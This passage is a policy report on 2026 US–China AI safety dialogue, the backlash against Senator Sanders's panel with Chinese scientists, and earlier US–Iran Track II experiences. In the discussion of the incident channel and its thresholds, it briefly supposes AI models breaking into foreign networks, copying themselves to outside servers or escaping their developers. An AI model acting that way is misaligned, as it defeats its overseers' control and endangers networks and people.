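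These studies all measure reactions to prosecutors, funding agencies and general hostility between 2016 and early 2022. The Select Committee began in 2023, so the effect of its letters and tip lines is still unmeasured. AAVMC (2025) warned that the SAFE Research Act would have a "chilling effect" on work with Chinese partners. The prediction is reasonable, but AAVMC represents veterinary colleges and so has an interest in the outcome.

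### How far the findings carry over to policy dialogue

Each of these studies concerns research ties such as joint papers, grants and students. None counts the people who stopped attending policy meetings.

The findings probably apply best to working AI scientists, particularly those of Chinese descent. These scientists could lose federal grants, they have to fill in disclosure forms, and their universities, under threat, are now auditing partnerships. They also include many of the Americans who can follow a technical argument in Mandarin and tell when a Chinese colleague is being evasive. If half of them worry about surveillance, organisers may lose them first.

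Former officials and think-tank staff face different risks. Few depend on research grants, and attending a seminar does not require filling in a form where an honest mistake could be a crime. They have more reason to fear losing a government job or a donation, which is closer to the professional pressure that Cerny and Truex measured. If backlash keeps only the scientists from attending, a dialogue on AI loses the people who know how the systems work.

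Small average effects also matter differently for joint research and unofficial dialogues. If 5 per cent of joint papers disappear, the rest are still worth reading. But a dialogue may depend on one or two people whom officials trust, so it could collapse if one of them left, or survive the loss of half its members if they stayed.

The House Select Committee on China has shown little interest in policy dialogue. In its *House China Committee Urges Commerce Department to Expand AI Safety Institute's Role* (2025), Moolenaar and the committee's senior Democrat said that the United States urgently needed to understand Chinese progress in AI. They did not propose talking to the developers of Chinese models, only testing the models and comparing them with American ones.

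A researcher could measure the effect on dialogue using Jia and colleagues' design. Organisers know whom they invited and who declined. If they shared those lists in confidence, the researcher could compare acceptance rates among invitees with and without federal grants, before and after the Pentagon's order of August 2026. With only a few dozen dialogues, the comparison would not detect a fall of 5 per cent, but it should detect one as large as Xie and colleagues found for federal grants.

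## The 2026 Senate panel with Chinese AI scientists and the official talks that followed

On 29 April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont hosted a public discussion of AI risk at the Capitol, and two Chinese scientists took part by video. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attacked Sanders for inviting them. Less than five months later, Bessent discussed AI risk with a Chinese vice premier. Most of the steps in between have public dates, so this case can be traced more closely than any other involving AI.

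### Talks before 2026

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue began in October 2019. John Allen, a retired Marine general who was then president of Brookings, led the American side, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, led the Chinese. The two sides focused on military AI, including which targets AI-enabled weapons should never attack and how much control humans should keep.

AI companies became involved in 2023. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had sent people to two confidential meetings in Geneva, in July and October 2023, with experts from Tsinghua and other state-backed Chinese institutions. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation better known for its work in the Middle East, convened the meetings, and the White House knew about them.

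Neither series seems to have provoked a public campaign like the one against Sanders. Both were held in private, and the Geneva meetings had ended by the time the newspaper described them. Fewer American politicians were thinking about AI in those years.

The first official talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, and Yang Tao of the foreign ministry led the Chinese one. American officials had said beforehand that they would not negotiate over export controls. Afterwards the American government complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese government about American restrictions. The harshest criticism came later from people who favour dialogue, such as Ryan Hass, who thought the officials had gone unprepared.

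### The panel and its critics

Sanders's event lasted about 75 minutes and anyone could watch it live, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). The speakers were Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT; David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal; Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance; and Zeng Yi, head of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Xue and Zeng had already joined the unofficial dialogues and signed the 2024 Beijing statement of the International Dialogues on AI Safety.

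Most of the attacks came before anyone on the panel had spoken. Bessent complained that Sanders was letting foreigners tell Americans how to regulate AI. According to Responsible Statecraft, he also argued that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard".

Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, objected to the lack of reciprocity. Beijing had just blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI start-up that had moved to Singapore, and had stopped the start-up's founders from leaving China during the review. In a post that Fox News quoted, Harrigan wrote that Sanders wanted to "hand them a seat at the table" while China was shutting American companies out. Michael Sobolik, a China specialist at the conservative Hudson Institute, was milder. He told Fox News that he respected Sanders's concerns about AI but thought them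 overstated, and that Americans should not "partner with foreign adversaries like the Chinese Communist Party" in discussing them.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen also called China's involvement "concerning", according to Stoll's *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade*. Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded the defense contractor Palantir, told Stoll that China was "desperate to use the left" to slow the United States down. Stoll added that China's government and military work closely with Tsinghua and that researchers have linked the university to hacking, including hacking that targeted organisations involved in trade talks with Alaska in 2018. These links are a reason for care in dealing with Tsinghua, but they aren't evidence about Xue.

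Sanders answered that if Trump could sit down with Xi, then "leading scientists in America can sit down with leading scientists in China", as Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) reported on the day of the event. His reply is a good answer to the suggestion that talking to Chinese people is disloyal in itself, but a weaker one to the complaint about authority. Voters had elected Trump, not Tegmark, to conduct foreign policy, although Sanders was not proposing that the scientists negotiate anything.

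The speakers' remarks gave Bessent's complaint little support. The sharpest criticism of American policy came from Tegmark, who said AI was less regulated than sandwiches. Zeng said people overestimate how much AI systems understand, and described 94 classes of safety threat that his institute had identified. Xue called the idea of a US-China AI race an "inaccurate narrative" and complained that international efforts were fragmented. A Chinese government adviser has an obvious interest in persuading Americans that there is no race, so the critics were right to expect some advocacy. They had less reason to worry about leaks, because everything the speakers said was also public online.

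The panel was a poor example of Track II diplomacy. Its host was a sitting senator, who can introduce bills and question officials, and it lacked the privacy and deniability that make such meetings useful to governments. The audience was mostly congressional staff and progressive activists, and the Chinese speakers could not have tried out a concession in front of them without Beijing and the public hearing about it.

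This also limits what the case can show about backlash. Sanders does not need a federal research grant or a security clearance, and he doesn't face voters again until 2030. His critics used press criticism, the mildest option they had. They were also attacking a political opponent for reasons that had little to do with China. In March Sanders had proposed halting construction of AI data centres, an idea that even Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, called "idiocy". A professor who receives a subpoena after a private meeting in Beijing is in a much weaker position, and the Sanders panel offers little evidence of how that professor would react.

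### From the Beijing summit to the September agreement

Trump and Xi met in Beijing on 14 and 15 May and agreed to begin a new round of talks on AI safety. On the first day of the summit, Bessent, who had attacked the panel barely two weeks earlier, told CNBC that "the two AI superpowers" would set up a protocol to "make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". Awesome Capital's blog post *Bessent* (2026) reproduces the remarks.

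Bessent saw no contradiction between attacking Sanders and supporting official talks with China. He thought China was willing to talk only because the United States was ahead. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* quotes him as saying that the government would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into its approach and then offer it to the world. The two positions are consistent, since he objected to Chinese scientists influencing American rules and wanted the United States to influence China instead.

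He repeated the argument at the Economic Club of New York in June, where he said the "biggest risk" of AI was China overtaking the United States. On 21 July, *US and China reportedly set to have AI talks in September* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) gave the first indication of when the talks would take place. On 9 September, less than two weeks before the talks, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) reported Bessent's warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race.

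The talks took place on Sunday 20 September at the Manhattan headquarters of the bank JPMorgan. Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and Li Chenggang, China's chief trade negotiator. Bessent proposed that the two governments tell each other about AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. He presented this as a channel for communication, not a treaty (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Li called the talks "not bad". China's published account of the meeting mentioned AI but not the American proposal.

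Four days later, Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry considered this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi arrived at the White House the same day and called for keeping AI under human control, while Trump resisted new curbs.

The visit at first appeared to have produced nothing formal on AI, and Kelly and colleagues said so on the afternoon of 25 September. Late that evening in Washington, already the 26th in Beijing, the White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents.

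The two governments described the agreement almost identically in the texts reprinted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). However, the White House promised the next exchange "by November", while Beijing promised it "in November". The White House also said that both countries would now call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, but the Chinese text still called it AI.

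Neither text explained how the channel would work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would count or what one government would have to tell the other. If an American laboratory finds that one of its models has broken into a foreign network during a test, its government may not want to tell Beijing that the model can do this. Without agreed thresholds, whoever is on duty would have to decide whether to report the incident.

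### What Shenzhen produced

Bessent had attacked a senator for hosting Chinese scientists, but on 10 November he described his own dialogue with China in a speech at the annual gala of the National Committee on United States–China Relations, which promotes such contact. According to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), he said the two presidents had never before met so often in one year.

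The speech gave the fullest official account of the agenda so far. Bessent expected the two countries to set up the incident channel and exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he also warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the countries' differences. He said the leaders' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue.

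A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi talked for about an hour on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting with a brief hug. The main result on AI emerged the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He said "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

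This agreement goes further than the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons, but it is vaguer. Nobody has defined a "major" military action, and approving a computer-generated list of several hundred targets could count as human involvement. A Pentagon directive first issued in 2012 already called for appropriate human judgment over the use of force, so Trump may have conceded little. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* at the end of November that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

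It is somewhat unclear what the Chinese side thinks it agreed to. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) says that Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, but it reports no agreement on military AI. The two sides did agree to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a news aggregator's summary, says that the leaders also agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety. That phrase deserves little weight because neither Bessent's interview nor the Xinhua report contains it. Trump spoke against global rules for AI at the same summit, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

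Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) said in September that a round of the dialogue would take place in November, but by early December neither government seems to have announced a session separate from the leaders' conversation. The two sides may be counting that conversation as the round, their officials may have met without announcing it, or the round may have been delayed. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, but a dated meeting of named officials would be better evidence that the dialogue exists than another conversation between the presidents.

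### What the case says about obstruction

The attacks on Sanders's panel did not prevent official talks. Bessent announced the plan for them 15 days after the panel and was leading them 144 days after it. They also began faster than the previous round, which started about six months after Biden and Xi put AI on the agenda in November 2023. Trump's and Xi's officials took about four months, in a year when criticism of contact was much louder.

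The official talks that followed refute a strong version of the obstruction claim, in which any prominent attack on unofficial contact makes talks politically impossible. They are a weak test of more modest versions. The obstruction claim is about leaders who see someone else attacked and conclude that they would be next. Here the most important critic, Bessent, belonged to the government that wanted the talks, so his attack put no pressure on that government.

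Trump had little reason to draw that conclusion. Republicans who had called Sanders naive would have had to call their own president naive too, and in theory a politician with a reputation for toughness gets more benefit of the doubt on China. A Democratic president who watched the same attacks might have decided to wait. The events of 2026 look largely consistent with the research on elite cues, if its findings also apply to negotiation.

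The order of events weakens the test further. AI safety was already on the agenda for Beijing when the panel met, and Sanders told his audience he was "surprised and delighted" to see it there. Both governments had by then done some of the work for a summit, and a few hostile posts about a senator were unlikely to undo it. Attacks on a private dialogue in 2025, before either president had committed himself, might have had a different effect.

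The attacks may have discouraged other senators from hosting Chinese scientists, or American researchers from appearing with them, but nobody has published evidence of either. Private dialogues did continue, and Americans attended several in China that summer.

### Looking for traces of unofficial work

If the preparation claim is right, unofficial work should be visible in what officials discussed or whom they sent. Xue's proposals to the panel are the best public material to compare with the official agenda. *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, says that he called for "safe zones" in which American and Chinese researchers could work together, and lists what they might do there.

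| Xue's proposal in April | Nearest item on the official agenda by November |
|---|---|
| Shared systems for monitoring risks | A channel for reporting serious incidents |
| Joint work on safety technology | An exchange of methods for testing models before release |
| Mutual recognition of standards | None announced |
| Protocols that let systems work together | None announced |
| Joint help for countries with little access to AI | None announced |

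Two of the five proposals have partial official counterparts, both of which are smaller commitments. The counterpart to monitoring risks together is telling a rival about an accident after it has happened, and the counterpart to sharing a laboratory is exchanging test methods.

Resemblance is weak evidence of influence when an idea is obvious. Washington and Moscow have had a hotline since 1963, and journalists immediately compared the AI channel to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone initially sees a 30 per cent chance that unofficial dialogues shaped the incident channel. Suppose also that the channel was certain to be on the agenda if they did, and 70 per cent likely to be there if they did not. Seeing it on the agenda then raises the estimate only to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7), or about 38 per cent. An odd detail that appeared first in a private paper and then in an official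 text would be much stronger evidence, but no such detail is public.

Bessent proposed the channel, and the Chinese took several days to accept, which also counts against a route through Xue. If Xue's ideas had travelled through the Chinese government, Beijing would probably have proposed the channel. The idea more likely came from an American source. The Institute for Security and Technology, where Kelly and colleagues work, promotes CATALINK, a secure crisis communication system for governments, and other Washington think tanks have written about AI incidents for years. This would still count as unofficial preparation, but it would involve Americans advising Americans and would not have required meetings with Chinese scientists.

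The agreement on human control of military decisions more plausibly grew out of Track II dialogue, since it extends the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons that Jack Shanahan credited to such dialogue. But leaders also have a simpler reason to support the principle, since no president wants a machine to start a war without presidential approval.

The staffing of the talks supports the preparation claim even less. According to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, a report of the Commerce Ministry's September briefing, He and Bessent conducted the first AI dialogue as heads of their countries' trade teams. Neither man is known for attending private dialogues on AI, and there is no known equivalent of Jerome Wiesner, who went from Pugwash to the Kennedy White House. However, the governments have not named the members of the working-level teams that continued the Manhattan talks on the Monday,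 and those teams could easily include a few veterans of private dialogues.

Preparation would also help working-level staff most. A Treasury Secretary can propose an incident channel after a short briefing, but it takes someone who understands how developers test models to decide that an alert is due when a model copies itself to an outside server or finds a flaw in a widely used operating system. By late November the governments had announced nothing on the points that unofficial experts could most easily have worked out for them. Either the experts have not done that work or officials have not used it.

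### Other explanations for the talks

New cyber capabilities explain the timing of the talks better than the panel does. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model showed that AI could find serious software flaws much faster than before, and the Treasury began working with the 11 largest American banks to patch theirs. Bessent expected similar jumps in models from Google and OpenAI. His remarks in Beijing about keeping models away from non-state actors closely fit this worry. So does a report in the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, cited by Stanciuc, that the American side planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of AI agents in September, and to ask laboratories in both countries to share threat information.

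The panel's speakers, by contrast, mainly feared losing control of systems more capable than people, and Krueger thought that companies could build such systems within five years. The phrases "human control" in Xi's speeches and "human judgment" in Bessent's may partly reflect that fear. Governments could also use an incident channel to warn each other about a system that had escaped its developers. But a government concerned only about criminals with hacking tools would have proposed much the same agenda.

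Bessent and He took part in the AI talks because they were already responsible for tariffs, and the September meeting was the eighth round of their consultations. *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) quotes Bessent in June describing himself as one of the point people on AI policy and the point person on economic relations with China. Adding AI to an existing meeting was easier than creating a new delegation, as Biden's officials had to do. It also meant that an AI dialogue could survive a bad month, because the two sides would still need to discuss soybeans and tariffs. But a collapse of the trade truce, which runs until 10 January 2027, could also end the AI talks.

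The two presidents also wanted something to announce at each of the four meetings they planned for 2026. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng that the two sides might start with relatively easy subjects such as farm trade to build trust, because AI and chip controls were contentious. An incident channel is one of the easier AI topics, since it costs little and restrains neither side.

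Trump's decisions suggest that he had become somewhat more worried about AI but still cared more about staying ahead of China. In May he put off signing an order that asked companies to share advanced models with the government before release, because he feared it would help China catch up. He signed it less than two weeks later. In September he agreed to the incident channel but said he was reluctant to add guardrails.

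Together these three causes explain when the talks began, who led them and most of what they covered. Unofficial dialogue influenced the details at most. It may have had a larger effect years earlier, by making Chinese and American officials familiar with the idea that the two countries could discuss AI safety.

### Whether hawks narrowed the agenda

Greer said in September that the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chip-making equipment, the subject Beijing most wanted to reopen. The governments continued to change those controls outside the talks. Around the time of the Beijing summit, reports said Washington had approved sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful but not top-level AI chip, and Bessent told CNBC that this was a matter for the Commerce Department. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened the rules, including for overseas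 data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

Hawkish pressure probably helped keep chips out. At a Hudson Institute event in June, Senator Jim Banks of Indiana and Representative Brian Mast of Florida, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, discussed export controls and warned about China eroding the American lead. Both would have opposed a president who traded chips for safety promises.

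But the administration had its own reasons to keep chip controls out of any bargain. Bessent, its negotiator, believed that China had agreed to talk because it was behind, so giving up the controls would have removed its motive for talking. Scott Singer, a prominent organiser of unofficial (Track II) talks on AI, would also exclude the controls. Since both men agreed with the hawks on this, it is hard to say how much the hawks affected the outcome.

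Leaving out chip controls may even have helped. At Geneva in 2024, the two sides had come to discuss different things. In Manhattan, everyone knew the controls would not be discussed, and within a week the two governments had agreed on an incident channel. In Putnam's terms, such a channel resembles arms control and suits a narrow agenda.

The agreement sets no limit on what either country may build, creates no inspections, and requires nothing of companies. This is the clearer sign of domestic pressure, although Trump's dislike of regulation, which predates the attack on Sanders, is enough to explain it. The attack and the weak agreement may both come from a widespread belief in Washington that rules would help China win.

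Chip policy could still damage the dialogue. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see the new curbs, an unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington as threats to the détente. Bessent insists that competition will not affect the agreement on military AI, but China's suspension of arms control talks in 2024 is a reason to doubt this.

### How legislators divided

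In April, according to Responsible Statecraft, Sanders was the only prominent American politician calling for serious international cooperation on AI risk. In September, Gregory Meeks, Ami Bera and Sara Jacobs led 26 House Democrats in urging AI diplomacy with China. Trump had already agreed to talks, which made their position safer because a Republican who attacked them would also have been criticising the White House.

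Republican warnings were mostly about China and rarely about the talks. Mast called America the "superhero" and China the potential "supervillain" of AI. He said that if the United States has a powerful model six days before China does, it can find and fix holes in its own systems, but if China has one first, it can use those six days to attack. This reasoning supports staying ahead, and it equally supports agreeing on a way to report attacks quickly, though Mast did not draw that second conclusion. Banks called the race a moral one that the United States must not lose to its "biggest adversary". Neither senior Republican is on record as demanding that Bessent cancel his meetings.

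Republican legislators' restraint may not last under another president. Party loyalty gives them a reason to tolerate from Trump what they would condemn in a Democrat, and they could revive the objections they made to Sanders if they opposed the negotiator.

Concern about AI on the populist right complicates the division. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, has called AI one of the "most dangerous technologies in the history of mankind". Senators Josh Hawley of Missouri and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee have proposed restricting its use in fields such as medicine and banking. On domestic regulation they are closer to Sanders than to Andreessen. Their support could protect a president who wanted to go further with China, since voters would not suspect them of being soft on Beijing.

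So far there is little sign that they want to. Hawley also wrote the bill that would ban most joint AI research with China. His fear of the technology and his fear of China both lead him to want less of it built with anyone Beijing controls. In polls, voters similarly want AI under control but worry about falling behind. Someone who believes that AI could be catastrophic and that Beijing would cheat on any deal can consistently oppose both the AI companies and the talks.

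After the Republicans' losses in the November midterm elections, Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, would normally take over from Mast as chair in January 2027. He could then hold hearings on why the November round is so hard to find, and invite the scientists to testify.

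## Participants' accounts: careers, arrests and the precautions organisers take

People who organise and attend Track II dialogues have described how backlash harms them and how they try to avoid it. Their fullest accounts concern the United States and Iran, which have had no diplomatic relations since 1980. Politicians in both countries have attacked people for unofficial contact, yet the two governments negotiated a nuclear agreement in 2015.

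### How results reach officials

Researchers call the movement of results from a dialogue into government "transfer". According to Global Brief's *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (2015), ideas usually transfer, and sometimes people do. Transfer can also happen when the subject isn't technical. Cuhadar (2009), in *Assessing transfer from track two diplomacy*, compared four Israeli-Palestinian initiatives on water and on Jerusalem, and found similarities in what they contributed to official negotiations.

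One American-Iranian dialogue is documented in unusual detail. The United Nations Association of the USA and the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, an American foundation, held 14 meetings between 2002 and 2008, mostly in Stockholm. Slim (2010) reviewed the dialogue for the foundation in *The U.S.-Iran Track II Dialogue (2002–2008)*, using the meeting reports and 11 interviews with participants, former American officials and Iran experts.

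The Americans consulted officials before meetings and briefed the State Department, the National Security Council and Congress afterwards. They often put officials' questions to the Iranians and reported back. One participant told Slim that the Bush administration had thought Iran's government was about to collapse, and that the briefings convinced key officials it would survive. In 2005 the two sides wrote a joint paper proposing a diplomatic framework modelled on the 1972 Shanghai Communiqué between the United States and China. Senior State Department officials discussed the paper with the American participants that September, but the two governments did not take up the framework.

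People sometimes had more effect than papers. Slim describes a dialogue during Tajikistan's civil war whose members included three delegates to the official negotiations that began in 1994. Four members later joined the commission that oversaw the peace agreement. DiMaggio, in *Track II Diplomacy*, wrote in 2010 that several Americans from the dialogues with Iran held key positions in the Obama administration. On the Iranian side, the organisers of the Stockholm meetings regularly briefed Iran's ambassador to the United Nations. Mohammad Javad Zarif held that post from 2002 to 2007, became foreign minister in 2013 and negotiated the nuclear agreement. (Zarif knew many Americans already, so the dialogue deserves only some of the credit.)

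Opponents of unofficial dialogue can attack its participants more easily than the idea itself. Applicants for an American security clearance have to declare foreign contacts, and congressional committees can demand records about serving officials. Someone who enters government after attending dialogues, as Pugwash members did under Kennedy, has a record of meetings that critics can present as evidence of disloyalty. The State Department's China specialists lost their careers in a similar way in the 1950s, and people who had dealt with Iran faced similar attacks in 2023.

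### The Iran Experts Initiative

That September two news organisations published stories based on thousands of emails to and from Mostafa Zahrani, who had run the Iranian foreign ministry's think tank. According to Semafor's *Inside Iran’s influence operation* (2023), the ministry had started the Iran Experts Initiative in 2014 to build ties with second-generation Iranians at Western universities and think tanks. Zahrani's institute was well suited to host it because it had convened many of the earlier Track II meetings with Americans.

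Three exchanges caused most of the trouble:

- Adnan Tabatabai, a German academic, offered to help write an essay that could appear under a former Iranian official's name. Zarif accepted, but it is unclear whether anything came of it. Tabatabai has questioned whether the emails are authentic. A forensic examination, commissioned by one of the news organisations, found nothing in the metadata to suggest forgery.
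- Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, which works to prevent and end wars, sent Zahrani a draft article and invited comments. The article appeared 12 days later with minor changes of wording.
- Ariane Tabatabai, an American academic who is not related to Adnan, asked Zahrani whether to accept an invitation to a workshop in Israel. Zahrani advised against it, and there is no evidence that she went. She also told him that she would "bother" him before testifying to Congress.

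In April 2015, Iranian diplomats sent their superiors ten documents listing what members of the group had published or said in the media during the week after a preliminary nuclear deal. The diplomats were claiming credit for this coverage but did not show that they had influenced any of it. The members favoured a compromise that the Obama administration also wanted, so many would probably have written much the same without encouragement from Tehran.

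The emails mattered in Washington because of Robert Malley, President Biden's envoy for Iran and a former head of Crisis Group. Ariane Tabatabai had served on his negotiating team and was by then chief of staff to an assistant secretary of defense. Vaez was a close associate. Iran International's *Inside Tehran’s Soft War*, the harsher of the two stories, called the experts part of a network "formed and guided by Tehran". (The channel is based in London and opposes the Iranian government.)

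Republicans in both chambers called for an investigation, The Free Press noted in *Inside Iran's Influence Operation*, its reprint of the Semafor article. The House Oversight Committee then subpoenaed the State Department for information on Malley and Tabatabai, according to The Nation's *Disinformation and Deception in Tehran and Washington*. Republican senators also asked the Pentagon to suspend Tabatabai's clearance.

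Crisis Group replied that the initiative was an "informal platform" for meeting Iranian officials and that nobody could direct the participants. It said it routinely shows relevant text to the parties in a conflict and that its own editors approve everything its staff publish. The European Council on Foreign Relations, which also had a fellow in the group, said it always paid the core costs of its staff's research trips.

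These answers are fair about the draft article, because a group that wants to end a conflict has to know how each side will react to its proposals. They are less convincing about asking a foreign ministry which invitations to accept, though a scholar of Iran who offends the ministry may never get another visa. Bret Stephens, a *New York Times* columnist who has long opposed the nuclear agreement, found no conclusive evidence of wrongdoing in the emails, according to a commentary from the Hoover Institution. His verdict should count for more than Crisis Group's because it went against his known views.

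The US Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people to register if they try to influence American policy at a foreign government's request or direction. In 2021 prosecutors charged Kaveh Afrasiabi, an Iranian academic living near Boston, with violating the act through his work for Iran's UN mission. He denied acting as an agent, and President Biden pardoned him before trial. No member of the Iran Experts Initiative is known to have faced such a charge.

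The State Department suspended Malley's clearance in April 2023, five months before the leak, and has never publicly explained why. That timing doesn't fit well with the way his case is often cited, as a warning about contact with Iran. Two senior Republicans wrote in 2024 that they understood he had moved classified documents to his personal email and phone. The department's inspector general found that year that officials did not follow normal procedure in handling the suspension. By the time Biden left office, prosecutors had announced no charges and Malley had gone to teach at Princeton and Yale.

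Robert Malley had already lost a position over such contact in 2008, when he stopped advising Barack Obama's presidential campaign after a newspaper asked about his meetings with Hamas. He had held the meetings as part of his work for Crisis Group. Obama hired him six years later.

Tabatabai stayed at the Pentagon. A senior official told Congress that the department was checking whether it had followed the rules in granting her clearance. The department then said it had "thoroughly and properly vetted" her. She later took a post overseeing military education and training.

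The leak does not seem to have stopped official contact between the United States and Iran. The two governments completed a prisoner exchange that month, and Donald Trump opened nuclear talks with Tehran in April 2025. But a young researcher of Iranian descent who hopes to work in government now has a good reason to turn down a meeting with Iranian diplomats.

### Punishment on the rival's side

Critics in Tehran distrusted the same people as critics in Washington, but for opposite reasons. Vaez has been unable to travel to Iran since June 2014, even to see his family, according to International Crisis Group's *Questions from Semafor/Iran International on ICG's Relationship with Iran's Foreign Ministry* (2024). He sent Zahrani the article that same month. In 2023 Iranian state media accused Malley and some members of the initiative of trying to stir up ethnic unrest, and the *Tehran Times*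 wrote of Malley's "suspicious interactions with his aides of Iranian descent".

Iranians who had attended the earlier dialogues fared worse. DiMaggio, who directed the Asia Society's Iran programme, reports that hardliners began accusing them of a pro-American agenda by early 2008. Most have since faced censure and some prosecution. Universities demoted some professors or took away their teaching duties, and the authorities restricted foreign travel. In 2010 the intelligence ministry labelled several American and European organisations involved in Track II "subversive".

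According to an Iranian participant whom Slim quotes, the disappointment that followed President Bush's "axis of evil" speech in January 2002 emboldened Iranian conservatives, who said the Americans had used the reformist president, Mohammad Khatami. It also delayed the first Stockholm meeting. A hostile speech in one country can therefore unintentionally create a backlash in the other, where the backlash may do more harm.

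The best-known Iranian arrest is that of Hossein Mousavian, who was on the nuclear negotiating team until 2005. The authorities detained him on 30 April 2007, and an official told an Iranian news agency that the reason was his "connections and exchange of information with foreign elements", as the Los Angeles Times' *Iran arrests ex-nuclear negotiator* reported. At the time he worked at a research centre linked to former president Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, according to Fathi's *Iran Charges Former Nuclear Negotiator with Spying* (2007). DiMaggio names the same centre as a convener of Track II meetings.

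Mousavian was also an ally of Rafsanjani, whom President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad had beaten in the 2005 election. RFE/RL's *Iran* (2007) quoted the view that the arrest was partly about the coming parliamentary elections. The outcome is consistent with that view, since a court acquitted him of espionage, convicted him of propaganda against the government and suspended the sentence (JURIST's *Iran ex-nuclear negotiator acquitted of espionage charges*, 2007). The intelligence ministry again accused him of spying three years later, when he was at Princeton (RFE/RL's *Former Nuclear Negotiator Was A Spy, Says Iranian Ministry*, 2010). In November 2023 House Republicans, who thought him too close to Tehran, asked Princeton why it employed him.

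China's detention of Michael Kovrig had even less to do with anything said at a meeting. Kovrig, a Canadian diplomat on leave, was Crisis Group's adviser on north-east Asia. China seized him in Beijing on 10 December 2018, nine days after Canada arrested an executive of the Chinese company Huawei at the request of the United States. The authorities accused him of spying, and the foreign ministry also said that Crisis Group had not registered under China's law on foreign organisations. China held him for more than 1,000 days and freed him when the executive was allowed to go home. His work did not cause the dispute, but it put him within reach of a government that wanted a hostage and made the spying charge plausible.

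Chinese technology companies showed a milder kind of caution in July 2026, when they would not meet the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, on its first visit to China in seven years. Razdan reports that the commission's members met Chinese officials and think-tank experts, and that its vice-chairman, Mike Kuiken, called the missing meetings "itself a data point". Because this was an official delegation, its experience is a poor guide to how the companies would treat scientists. The companies also had a commercial reason to stay away, since anything they said could appear in a report recommending new restrictions on them.

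Punishment of participants in Iran did more to end the private dialogues than any American attack on them. In September 2007 the foreign minister told the Stockholm organisers that Tehran was suspending all Track II activity, and only two small meetings followed. Serious nuclear negotiations still began in 2013, after Hassan Rouhani, who wanted a deal, won the presidency. As in Israel in 1992, a change of government mattered more than what had happened to participants in the earlier talks.

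### What organisers do, and what it costs

Briefing officials is the oldest precaution. George Shultz, Reagan's Secretary of State, worried in office that private initiatives would confuse other countries about American policy. He recalls in *Foreword for Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* that more than once he had foreign governments told "in no uncertain terms" that Washington had nothing to do with such an initiative. Organisers who keep officials informed are less likely to be disowned in this way, and are harder to accuse of working against their own government.

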